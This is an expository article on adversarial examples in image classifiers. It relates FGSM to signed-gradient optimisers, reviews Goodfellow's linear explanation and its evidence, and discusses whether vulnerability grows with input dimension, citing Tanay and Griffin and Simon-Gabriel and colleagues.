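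Training a network to tolerate changes to its weights also helps it somewhat against changes to its input. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, point out that in a layer z = Wx, changing the input by r adds Wr to the output, and changing the weights by D adds Dx. Either way, the later layers receive a shifted z. In one comparison, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which perturbs the weights during training, raised accuracy under a strong attack from 3.4% to 25.4% and accuracy on unaltered inputs from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training with a Euclidean limit on the input changes did much better under attack, at 57.5%, but reached only 64.2% on unaltered inputs.

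### One picture and one bounded step

Even when a training step and FGSM both use the correct label, they differ in how many pictures determine each update. A training step averages the weight gradient over a batch, so if one picture's gradient would raise a weight and another's would lower it, the two partly cancel. FGSM uses the gradient of a single picture. Programs usually attack a whole batch at once, but each picture's loss normally depends only on its own pixels, so each picture still gets its own pattern of signs. Averaging the loss over 64 pictures divides every input gradient by 64, which doesn't change any sign.

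Training also takes many more steps than FGSM, which takes one. With 50,000 pictures, batches of 256 and 200 passes through the data, as in some of the CIFAR-10 runs by Foret and colleagues, training takes about 39,000 steps. Even the multi-step attacks that Shafahi and colleagues used to test their models took only 20 or 100 steps.

Ordinary gradient descent has no cap like ε. The learning rate only scales each step, so a weight can end up far from where it started.

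### Why the exact mirror image is signed descent

Pardo ends the slides by asking why FGSM multiplies the sign of the gradient by a fixed step size instead of using the gradient itself. FGSM uses the sign because the attack limits the change to each pixel separately. This means FGSM isn't exactly an ordinary training step in reverse, because gradient descent also uses the size of each partial derivative.

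The exact counterpart of gradient descent is gradient ascent on the input, x′ = x + α∇ₓJ. With α = 0.1, this lowers the score in the 100-input example by only 0.012, whereas a training step at the same rate raises it by 1.19. The effects differ because that of a training step is proportional to the sum of the squared inputs, which is 100 here, while that of gradient ascent on the input is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 1. Using the sign lets the attacker choose the size of the change directly, without finding a learning rate that suits the model.

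The exact counterpart of FGSM in training is signed descent:

θ ← θ − α · sign(∇θJ)

Every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, α. Training with gradient signs is older than FGSM; the optimiser RPROP used them in 1993. In *signSGD*, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied the version that estimates the gradient from a batch. They focused on training across many machines, where sending gradients takes much of the time. A sign needs one bit, while a full number usually needs 32. Each machine sends its signs to a central server, which returns the majority vote for each weight.

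An FGSM attacker normally computes the exact gradient for one picture, but a training batch gives only an estimate of the gradient over all the training data, so some of its signs may be wrong. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong sign for a given weight is at most the standard deviation of the noise divided by the size of the true rate. If the noise is a tenth of the rate, the sign is wrong at most one time in ten. Wrong signs are therefore concentrated among weights with small rates, where they do less harm.

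They also ask when discarding the sizes is a good idea. Their answer uses a measure of how evenly a gradient is spread over its n entries:

density = (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)² / (n(g₁² + … + gₙ²))

The density is 1 if all the entries have the same size, and 1/n if only one of the n entries is nonzero. Signed steps do well when the gradient is dense and the noise affects only a few weights, because no noisy weight can move further than the others. They do worse when the gradient is sparse, because they also move many weights with tiny gradient entries by the full step, sometimes in directions where the loss curves sharply. Bernstein and colleagues found that gradients and noise were both dense in the networks they measured, and that signSGD trained about as fast as ordinary gradient descent on batches.

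The density of the gradient matters in the attack too. When a signed step and a Euclidean step have the same length, the first-order rise in the loss from the signed step is the rise from the Euclidean step multiplied by the square root of the density. In the two-pixel example, the input gradient (−0.5, 1) has a density of 0.9, whose square root is 0.95. This is why the signed step lowered the score by 0.30 and the Euclidean step by 0.32.

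### Signed descent in current optimisers

Adam, a widely used deep learning optimiser, is closely related to signed descent. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to the first divided by the square root of the second. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that without averaging, the update becomes g/√(g²), which is sign(g). With averaging, the two methods can differ a lot. If a weight's gradient alternates between +1 and −1, its average is close to zero and Adam barely moves the weight, while signed descent keeps moving it back and forth by the full α.

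The same algebra applies to inputs. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) treats the gradient's sign in multi-step attacks as the gradient divided by the square root of its square, and replaces that divisor with one that depends on earlier steps.

Bernstein and Newhouse also explain in what sense signed descent is "steepest". The steepest direction depends on how we measure the length of a step. Suppose we choose the change Δ in the weights to minimise

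g·Δ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²

The first part is the predicted change in the loss, and the second penalises long steps, with λ setting how strongly. If we measure length with the Euclidean norm, the best choice is Δ = −g/λ, which is gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/λ. Under the max norm, the penalty depends only on the largest entry. If that entry has size s, the other weights can also move by s at no extra cost, so the best step moves every weight by s against its rate. This lowers the first part by s times the sum of the absolute rates, written ‖g‖₁, and adds a penalty of λs²/2. The total is lowest at s = ‖g‖₁/λ, so

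Δ = −(‖g‖₁/λ) · sign(g)

The step has the same direction as signed descent, but its length still depends on the gradient. SignSGD replaces that length with a constant α, and FGSM replaces it with a constant ε. *OmniOpt* (2026), a survey of optimisers, points out that solving for the best step within a fixed norm limit discards the gradient's magnitude, so any scale has to come from the learning rate or a similar setting.

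There are independent reasons to choose the max norm for pixels, such as the precision of image files. Bernstein and Newhouse doubt that it is a natural measure for one long list of weights, and they call its success there a coincidence. The largest entry in the list is also the largest entry of some layer's weight matrix, so signed descent is also steepest descent under a second norm that treats each layer as a separate matrix. Bernstein and Newhouse suggest that signed steps may work well because they give every layer an update of a standard size, even when some layers have much larger gradients than others.

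Pethick, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs*, build training methods from the same problem that FGSM solves. Each step makes the change, within a fixed norm limit ρ, that has the lowest inner product with the gradient g. Under the max norm, this change is −ρ · sign(g), so its size does not depend on the size of the gradient. They first average gradients over recent steps, because the sign of a noisy gradient gives a biased update.

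Their analysis also shows that the contrast between bounded attacks and unbounded training does not always hold. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction μ at each step. Combined with signed steps of size ρ, this keeps every weight between −ρ/μ and ρ/μ. FGSM also limits each entry to a range, but that range is centred on the entry's starting value instead of zero.

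Pethick and colleagues use different norms for different layers, and report faster training than with Adam on language models with up to 3 billion weights. One of the norms gives the update used by Muon, an optimiser that treats each layer's gradient as a matrix. A matrix stretches different directions by different factors, called singular values. Muon sets all these factors to 1, much as the sign function sets the size of every entry to 1. *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Tao, Yu and Zhang, 2026) says that developers now commonly use Muon to train very large language models.

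Tao and colleagues prove that signSGD can need fewer gradient calculations than ordinary gradient descent, by a factor of up to the number of weights. They assume that the noise affects only a few weights, and they measure progress by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. No such gain is possible under the usual Euclidean assumptions, because ordinary gradient descent already has the best worst-case guarantee. In their experiments with nanoGPT and LLaMA language models, both signSGD and Muon trained the models faster than ordinary gradient descent.

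## The linear explanation and its original evidence

### Pockets of error

Before 2014 the leading guess about adversarial examples was that they are rare "pockets" of error scattered among correct answers. Szegedy and colleagues had found that their networks classified new pictures well, yet every picture they tried had a misclassified one very close to it. They suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so a test set hardly ever contains one, but also dense, like the rational numbers, so that one lies near every picture. There is a fraction between any two real numbers, yet a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction. Szegedy and colleagues added that they had no deep understanding of how often such errors occur.

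Other researchers blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. A very flexible function can give the right answer on every training picture and still bend sharply between them. On this view, averaging several models or regularising them more strongly should remove many of the errors.

The comparison with fractions can't be literally true of an ordinary neural network, because the network's scores change continuously with the input. If a wrong class has the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score at every point close enough. Each error therefore lies in a region of inputs that the network misclassifies the same way, and the open question was how large these regions are.

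In a calculation that had little to do with pockets, Szegedy and colleagues also worked out upper limits on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers with weights could stretch a small change to its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 800,000, so a tiny change to a picture could become a large change in the scores without any sharp bends in the network's function. But real perturbations may never approach these limits, and Szegedy and colleagues noted that the limits don't explain why different networks make the same mistakes.

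Goodfellow and colleagues thought these shared mistakes were the main problem for the overfitting view. If errors come from accidental bends, a network with different starting weights should bend in other places, and an attack on the first network should rarely fool the second. *What are adversarial examples?*, a set of notes on one of Goodfellow's lectures, describes how this shifted suspicion from overfitting to underfitting. Perhaps the models were all too simple in the same way.

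### The argument step by step

The linear explanation has four steps:

1. A change smaller than the precision of the input should not change the predicted class.
2. In a linear model with n weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can shift the score by εmn, which grows with n.
3. Neural networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, because engineers design them that way to make training easy.
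4. A cheap perturbation that works on a linear model should therefore also fool a neural network.

Under the precision rule, a classifier makes a mistake if it assigns different classes to two inputs whose difference is too small for the camera or file format to record. Goodfellow and colleagues restrict the rule to problems with well-separated classes, where such a small difference can't separate one class from another. The panda example comes close to meeting this condition. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow explains that the perturbation changed the 32-bit numbers that went into the network but was too small to change the 8-bit version of the picture prepared for publication.

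The signed step changes each of the n products in w·x by ε times the size of its weight. These changes all move the score in the same direction, so they add up to εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score shifts by 0.1 for 100 inputs, 0.78 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 3.07 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The max norm of the perturbation is 0.01 in all three cases.

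Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A linear score depends on how well the input aligns with the weights, so a faint pattern that aligns perfectly can affect the score more than a much stronger one that doesn't. In the earlier model with 100 inputs, the perturbation outweighed an input with entries four times as large because all of the perturbation's entries moved the score in the same direction.

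The formula gives the size of the shift, but the predicted class changes only if the shift exceeds the margin. Tanay and Griffin (2016) find the linear argument unconvincing on this point in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, and report that some linear classifiers don't have adversarial examples.

Smaller weights reduce the shift, but they can also reduce the margin and accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on MNIST with increasing weight decay. The average distortion needed to bring accuracy to zero rose from 0.062 to 0.14, while test error rose from 7.4% to 20%. The linear classifier with the least weight decay was about as fragile as their networks with two hidden layers, whose accuracy fell to zero at average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065.

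Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the linear explanation extends to neural networks because engineers design the units to behave almost linearly. A ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero, and maxout units also consist of straight pieces. A sigmoid unit is curved, and its slope at an input of 6 is only a hundredth of its slope at 0. Training stalls where the slope is that small, so engineers tune sigmoid networks to work mostly near 0, where the curve is almost straight. Goodfellow and colleagues also apply the argument to LSTMs, a type of network for sequences such as text and speech.

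The linear explanation concerns only how a network responds to its input. A network can be nearly linear in its input but strongly nonlinear in its weights, a distinction also found in the lecture notes. For example, if a two-layer network without nonlinear activations computes w₂ × w₁ × x, doubling x doubles the output, but doubling both weights multiplies it by four.

### Sufficient cause or primary cause

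Goodfellow and colleagues claim that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is *sufficient* to cause adversarial examples. In the abstract of the 2014 paper, they make the stronger claim that linearity is the *primary* cause of neural networks' vulnerability to them.

The logistic regression result establishes the first claim. The model's score is exactly linear, and a signed step made it misclassify nearly every 3 and 7, so adversarial examples don't require depth, sharp bends or an excess of weights. But neural networks might still fail for a different reason, or for several. To support the second claim, we would want evidence that networks are close to linear over the distance an attack covers, and that models without this property resist attack.

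### What a successful step can show

Goodfellow and colleagues count the success of FGSM as evidence for the linear explanation. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at the original image. If the gradient's components kept changing sign within the perturbation budget, the step would work no better than random noise. Instead, the maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST digits.

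The success of a single FGSM step is evidence against a wildly curving loss, but it doesn't show that the loss is linear. The step works whenever the loss is high enough where the step ends, so it would also work on a smooth curve that rises slowly at first and then steeply.

The linear view also implies that errors should fill broad regions, because an attacker doesn't need exactly the right direction. Suppose a perturbation of the 100-input model has the best sign in 75 entries and the wrong sign in 25. The wrong entries cancel 25 of the right ones, so the perturbation has half the effect of a perfect signed step. With ε = 0.25 it lowers the score from 2 to 0.75, which doesn't change the prediction, but with any ε above 0.4 it succeeds. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the point it starts from, which would explain why one perturbation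 often works on many pictures.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the linear explanation on a maxout network by moving a picture of a 4 in both directions along the signed step, by increasing amounts, and plotting the score of each of the ten digits. The scores were "conspicuously piecewise linear". Wrong answers persisted over long stretches of the line, and the network gave the right answer only in a narrow range around the original picture. Goodfellow later repeated the experiment on a picture of a car, scaling the perturbation from −10 to 10, and again found that the scores were linear far from the data.

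The long stretches of wrong answers are good evidence that adversarial examples don't lie in tiny pockets, at least in this direction. The straightness of the scores is harder to interpret. A maxout network is made of piecewise linear parts, so its scores are piecewise linear along every line, and only the small number of bends is surprising. Most of the plotted line also lies far outside any reasonable perturbation budget, and the scores can be straight there but still bend near the original image, where the predicted class first changes.

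### A model that isn't linear

A more direct test is to attack a model that responds to its input in a different way. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each unit responds to how close an input is to a stored centre, μ. In a simple version, the probability that the unit gives its class is

p = exp(−β‖x − μ‖²)

where β sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. A linear score keeps rising as the input moves further in the direction of the weights. The RBF probability falls in every direction.

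Small changes still add up in this model, but they lower its confidence in its original answer without necessarily making it confident in another. If an attacker starts at the centre and changes 784 pixels by 0.25 each, the squared distance grows from 0 to 784 × 0.0625 = 49. With β = 0.1, the probability drops from 1 to less than 0.01.

On MNIST, a shallow RBF network had an error rate of 55.4% after a signed step with ε = 0.25. Its average confidence was 1.2% on the altered digits it got wrong and 60.6% on unaltered digits. Its confidence can fall below 10%, the minimum for the top class of a softmax over ten digits, because the RBF probabilities don't have to add up to 1. The linear softmax classifier had misclassified 99.9% of digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

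Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" in the weak sense that their wrong answers come with little confidence. The RBF network still mislabeled more than half of the digits. A stronger attack might have found more errors, because a single step based on the gradient at the original image works better against a linear model than a curved one. The experiment therefore links linearity to confident mistakes much more firmly than to mistakes in general.

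### Averaging models and modelling the data

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two rival ideas. One was that each network has its own accidental quirks, which averaging many networks should remove. They trained twelve maxout networks with different starting weights, different orders of training examples and different units switched off at random by dropout, a regularisation method. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the digits when they computed the signed step for the whole ensemble, and still misclassified 87.9% when they computed it from only one network.

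The second figure matters more because it shows that an attacker who knew only one of the twelve networks could defeat their average almost as easily as an attacker who knew them all. Most of the weakness must therefore have been common to the networks. Linearity could explain this, but so could their shared design, training data or training method.

The other idea was that classifiers fail because they learn only to tell the classes apart. A generative model learns what real inputs look like, so it might recognise an altered input as unnatural. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), because the generative model itself classifies the digits and is differentiable. Many other generative models need a separate classifier on top, which could be the part that fails. The MP-DBM misclassified 0.88% of unaltered digits and 97.5% of digits altered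 by a signed step of 0.25.

One such model can't rule out the whole approach, and the researchers accept that another form of generative training might help. In the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) gave a reason to doubt that it would be enough. Two models can describe the overall distribution of inputs almost equally well and still divide it between the classes very differently. Training that rewards only a good description of the inputs therefore does little to favor the model with the better division.

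### Confident answers on noise

If a model's scores keep growing linearly, it should also give confident answers to inputs that don't look like anything. Goodfellow and colleagues generated such "rubbish" inputs by drawing every pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For MNIST, a rubbish input has a Euclidean norm of about 28, and about half of its pixels are negative, which never happens in a real digit. They counted an error whenever a model gave any class a probability above 0.5.

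| Images | Model | Error rate on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | maxout network with a separate sigmoid for each class | 68% | 87.9% |
| MNIST | linear softmax classifier | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| MNIST | RBF network | 0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional maxout network | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The contrast between the RBF network and the others fits the linear explanation well. It also shows that misclassified inputs are not hard to find among inputs that don't resemble real pictures. The convolutional network labelled almost half of the inputs it got wrong as "frog" and none as "airplane". Goodfellow later described another network that labelled about 70% of noise samples as horses. To get a particular label, the researchers added a single gradient step to the noise. This succeeded 75.3% of the time on average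 across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and 24.7% of the time for "airplane", the hardest class.

Two details make the noise results weaker evidence about adversarial examples. First, the maxout network did worse than the exactly linear classifier with the same kind of output, so the degree of linearity can't be the only factor. Second, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on this kind of noise, without harming its accuracy on real digits, but adding a signed step to the noise still fooled it. A model can therefore improve on inputs far from the data and still be vulnerable to perturbations in chosen directions.

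### Easy to train, easy to perturb

If linearity is the problem, less linear models should help. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, but every model that was nonlinear enough to resist perturbation had a high error rate even on its training data. The shallow RBF network was trainable, but its units respond only near their centres, so they recognise few variations of a digit. A linear unit responds too broadly, to everything in a certain direction, including inputs unlike its training data.

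The researchers saw a general tension here: "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." Goodfellow (2017) explained in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* that training requires a change to a weight to have a large and predictable effect, while defence requires a change to an input to have a small or unpredictable effect.

These aims conflict because a layer's weight gradient, δxᵀ, and input gradient, Wᵀδ, both depend on δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If the later layers are so flat that δ is close to zero, neither the attacker nor the training algorithm has a useful gradient. An RBF unit has this problem when the input is far from its centre. With β = 0.1 and a squared distance of 100, its output is about 0.00005 and hardly changes when the input or the centre moves a little.

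The conflict isn't mathematically necessary, however. The entries of Wᵀδ can be small even when δ is large, if the contributions of different weights cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues also cite the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate essentially any continuous function. Such a network could stay nearly constant around each training picture and change only in between. A linear model can't do this, because a linear score that is constant around one picture is constant everywhere. So the difficulty is getting training to find a resistant function. Gradient descent didn't find one in the failed RBF experiments of 2014, but the researchers hoped that better optimisation methods would.

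### How Goodfellow later described the explanation

Goodfellow kept the linear explanation but made a more modest claim than "primary cause". He wrote in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that excessive linearity explains "many of the mistakes" on adversarial and rubbish inputs. The same article reports adversarial examples for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by finding the most similar training example. The 2016 lecture adds decision trees, whose output stays constant until an input value crosses a threshold. Neither model has a linear score, so linearity in the sense of the 2014 paper can't be the direct cause of all adversarial examples. The lecture also lists "various non-linear units" among the failed defences.

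By 2017 the emphasis had moved to gaps in the theory. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that researchers lacked good theoretical tools for describing adversarial examples, because finding them means solving a complicated nonlinear problem. A defence must also work on every possible input, while models normally handle only a tiny fraction of them.

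Goodfellow still thought that networks were too linear, and helped design a defence based on that idea. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaced each pixel with a row of ones and zeros before it reached the network. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This seemed to avoid the conflict between training and defence, because training needs gradients for the weights but not for the pixels, so an abrupt, nonlinear function at the input shouldn't make the network harder to train. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding appeared to raise accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 79%. The workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* presents this as support for the view that "many adversarial examples" come from networks that are too linear.

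The gain disappeared under a better attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that replaces the encoding with a smooth approximation during the backward pass. At a budget of 0.015, it cut the accuracy of a network with the encoding but no adversarial training to 1%, no better than a standard network's. With both the encoding and adversarial training, accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone. The encoding had mainly hidden the gradient. It may also have left the response roughly linear over many pixels, since a staircase follows a straight line on average and a larger change pushes more pixels over a step. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this defence than against the explanation behind it.

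Goodfellow also co-wrote a paper that proposed a different cause. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) listed excessive linearity as one common hypothesis and said that researchers had reached no consensus. They trained a network with squared units to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in 500 dimensions. With a million training points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points but still had adversarial examples. With an unlimited supply of training points, it had none. Squared units therefore didn't guarantee resistance, and the amount of data mattered even with the same network design. A quadratic function can still be nearly straight over a short distance, so the experiment doesn't rule out local linearity as a factor.

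In a June 2018 article based on a keynote lecture, Goodfellow recalled hoping that something simple would solve the problem and called the outcome disappointing. The best defences came from training models directly to resist a chosen range of changes, and they didn't protect against changes outside that range. A month later, in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) still attributed adversarial examples to "unreasonably linear extrapolation". But they warned that nobody knew what would happen once researchers fixed it, and that an equally troublesome kind of vulnerability might replace it.

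## Does vulnerability grow with the number of inputs?

An attacker who changes each input by ε can shift a linear score by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of inputs. If m and the margin stayed the same as n grew, a 400 × 400 photograph would be much easier to attack than a 32 × 32 one, but the formula doesn't specify how either changes with n.

### The score grows too

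Tanay and Griffin object that the score w·x is also a sum of n products. If the typical sizes of the weights and pixels stay the same, the score and the attacker's shift both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant. In the earlier model with 100 inputs, a signed step with ε = 0.2 cancelled the score of 2. If the model has 10,000 inputs, with weights still at ±0.1 and 60% of inputs still agreeing with their weights, the score is 600 − 400 = 200. A signed step shifts this score by 1,000ε, so the attacker still needs ε = 0.2 to cancel it.

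Tanay and Griffin tested whether vulnerability grows with the number of inputs, using MNIST 3s and 7s and a linear support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained to leave a wide gap between the classes. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51, and added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to both versions. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. To make the classifier fail on 99% of the digits, they had to move each digit a Euclidean distance of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra inputs did not change how vulnerable the classifier was.

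They also constructed a problem with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 × 100 pixels and has random noise in its left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class made no errors on new images. It gave the noisy pixels weights near zero and the right-half pixels roughly equal weights, so an attacker would have to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary. A person would also place that grey image halfway between the classes.

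Tanay and Griffin admit that this problem is very artificial, but it still shows that a linear model with many inputs is not necessarily vulnerable. The logistic regression result of Goodfellow and colleagues shows only that such a model can be vulnerable.

Tanay and Griffin also doubt that much can be learned about deep networks from the MNIST result. The linear model's perturbations are plainly visible, while the panda image that fooled GoogLeNet changed by one grey level. Goodfellow and colleagues saw no recognisable link between the linear model's weights and the digits, but to Tanay and Griffin the weights look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. So it isn't surprising that adding a faint 7 to a 3 can fool a simple model.

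### A boundary tilted close to the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary can tilt along one of the low-variation directions without changing the predictions on real images, but it may then pass very close to those images.

For example, suppose each input has two numbers. The first is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second is always 0. A classifier with the score x₁ is always right, and an attacker has to change x₁ by 1 to reach its boundary. A classifier with the score x₁ + 100x₂ is also always right, so test accuracy can't distinguish the two, but an attacker can reach its boundary by changing x₂ by 0.01. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, illustrate the same situation with data on a single line, where two classifiers agree on every real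 point and disagree once a point moves off the line.

The data don't have to be perfectly flat for this to work. Tanay and Griffin work through an example with normally distributed data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the predictions. Dimension still matters here, because a random perturbation is spread over thousands of directions and little of its length lies in the one where the classifier is vulnerable. This would explain why such a classifier withstands noise.

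The tilt here is the angle between the SVM's weights and those of a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average image. On the 3s and 7s, the angle was about 4° with the strongest regularisation and 83° with the weakest. As the angle grew, the perturbations became smaller and looked more like static. The number of inputs and the type of model stayed the same throughout.

Tanay and Griffin got the same result on the half-noise problem after replacing 5% of the images with pure noise. A regularised SVM tilted by 3° and had very weak adversarial examples. An unregularised SVM fitted every noisy training image, tilted by 87°, and misclassified images after barely perceptible changes. They therefore suspected that adversarial examples in deep networks are a symptom of overfitting, though they ran no experiments on deep networks.

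One of their results complicates that diagnosis. When they rescaled the MNIST pixels to have equal variance and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, the error rate fell to 1.2%, but the tilt was 86°. Rescaling had amplified the slight variation in some pixels, which encouraged the classifier to use them. A model can therefore do well on new images and still have a badly tilted boundary.

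### Weights shrink as inputs are added

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) still attributes the vulnerability to the classifier but corrects the formula. The expression εmn grows in proportion to n only if the average weight m stays fixed. In real networks it doesn't, because engineers start training with smaller random weights when a neuron has more inputs, to keep its output at a manageable scale.

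One neuron is enough to see the effect. Suppose it has n independent inputs with variance 1, and its random weights have mean 0 and variance v. Each product of a weight and an input has variance v, so the neuron's output has variance nv. To keep this at 1, v has to be 1/n, which makes a typical weight about 1/√n. A signed step then shifts the output by roughly

ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n

The output stays around 1 whatever n is. The shift per unit of ε is about 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The shift would stop growing only if the weights shrank in proportion to 1/n, but then the output would shrink towards zero, and a deep network with such weights couldn't be trained.

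For a deep network, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculate the gradient of an output with respect to a pixel by adding up the contributions of all the paths between them. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, or nothing if a ReLU on the path outputs zero. Because the weights are independent with mean zero, the cross terms vanish when we take the expected square of the sum. A wider layer adds more paths, but its weights are smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly. The expected square is therefore 1/n, so a typical entry of the input gradient is about 1/√n, as for the single neuron, regardless of the network's depth and width.

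The proof covers fully connected and ordinary convolutional networks at the start of training. It doesn't cover residual connections, which let input skip a layer. Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, is an exception because its fixed weights are smaller than the random initial weights. In experiments, networks with average pooling were more robust, but less so than the theory predicts.

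Training changes the weights, so the researchers tested whether the result still held afterwards. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with the same number of weights at each size. The multi-step attack could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of a grey level. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute input-gradient entries still grew like √n, and vulnerability grew with it. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size.

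Adversarial training with a multi-step attack weakened the dependence of vulnerability on image size and, at high enough strengths, removed it. As the strength increased, accuracy stayed almost unchanged until about the point where the dependence disappeared, then started to fall. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was also the same at every image size, as if the networks had learned to shrink the enlarged images back to 32 × 32.

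A further experiment used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs. The researchers shrank 256 × 256 pixel images to make the smaller versions, so the extra pixels in the larger ones contained real detail. Vulnerability depended on dimension in much the same way, but adversarially trained networks reached better trade-offs with the large photographs than with the small ones. More pixels can therefore help a defender if they add information and the training makes good use of it.

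Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the length of training also affects the input gradient. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 × 256, the test error kept falling throughout training, but after about 40 to 50 passes through the data, the loss and the input gradients on test images began to grow. On the training images, the gradients shrank and no longer depended on n. The networks seem to become flat around the training examples and to keep something like their original steep gradients elsewhere. Stopping early made them less vulnerable but lowered their accuracy by a few points.

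### When the margin keeps up

Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging images did not affect vulnerability, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a large effect. The difference can come from how a model divides its weight among copies of the same pixel. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to 256 × 256 turns each pixel into 64 identical copies. Suppose the original pixel had a weight of 0.8. An SVM penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest if each copy gets 0.8/64 = 0.0125. A signed step on the copies then shifts the score by 0.8ε, the same as before enlargement.

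Random starting weights behave differently. If each copy has an independent weight of about 0.1, positive or negative, most of the weights cancel, and the 64 together typically add up to about 0.8 in size. A real image, in which all the copies are equal, therefore gets about the same contribution as before. But an attacker can move each copy in the direction of its own weight and shift the score by 6.4ε, eight times as much. The boundary is tilted along differences between copies, which never occur in the data.

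For a linear model in general, the signed step that brings the score to zero has

ε = |score| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The table applies this to inputs of ±1 and weights that shrink like 1/√n.

| Inputs | Size of each weight | Inputs that agree with their weights | Score | Sum of absolute weights | ε that cancels the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 60% | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 51% | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |
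| 10,000 | 0.01 | 60% | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |

If the score is still 2 with 10,000 inputs, the model is ten times as fragile as the small one. If 60% of the inputs still have the same sign as their weights, the score rises to 20 and the two models are equally robust. Vulnerability therefore depends on whether the margin grows as fast as the sum of the absolute weights.

Before training, the score doesn't grow as fast as the attacker's shift when inputs are added, because random weights match the signs of only about half the inputs and the contributions mostly cancel. Training increases the number of matches, but a very large margin barely lowers the loss further, since a score of 6 already gives the correct label a probability of 99.8%. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because it enlarges the score and the attacker's shift equally.

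### Theorems that blame the data

Other researchers attribute vulnerability to the geometry of high-dimensional data, which would make any classifier vulnerable, linear or not. Their arguments rely on concentration of measure, the property that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that isn't tiny.

The cube of all possible images, with every pixel between 0 and 1, has this property. For any region that fills at least half of the cube, the share of the cube more than a Euclidean distance t from that region is at most e^(−πt²), which is 4% for t = 1 and less than one in 200,000 for t = 2. This bound doesn't depend on n, but typical distances grow with n. Two random points in the cube are about 23 apart for CIFAR-10 and 158 apart for 224 × 224 colour photographs, so a distance of 2 is relatively shorter in the larger space.

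In a random image with n independent pixels, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average brightness typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.29/√n. Changing every pixel by that amount can bring the average back to 0.5. The Euclidean norm of the whole change is √n × 0.29/√n = 0.29, which does not depend on n.

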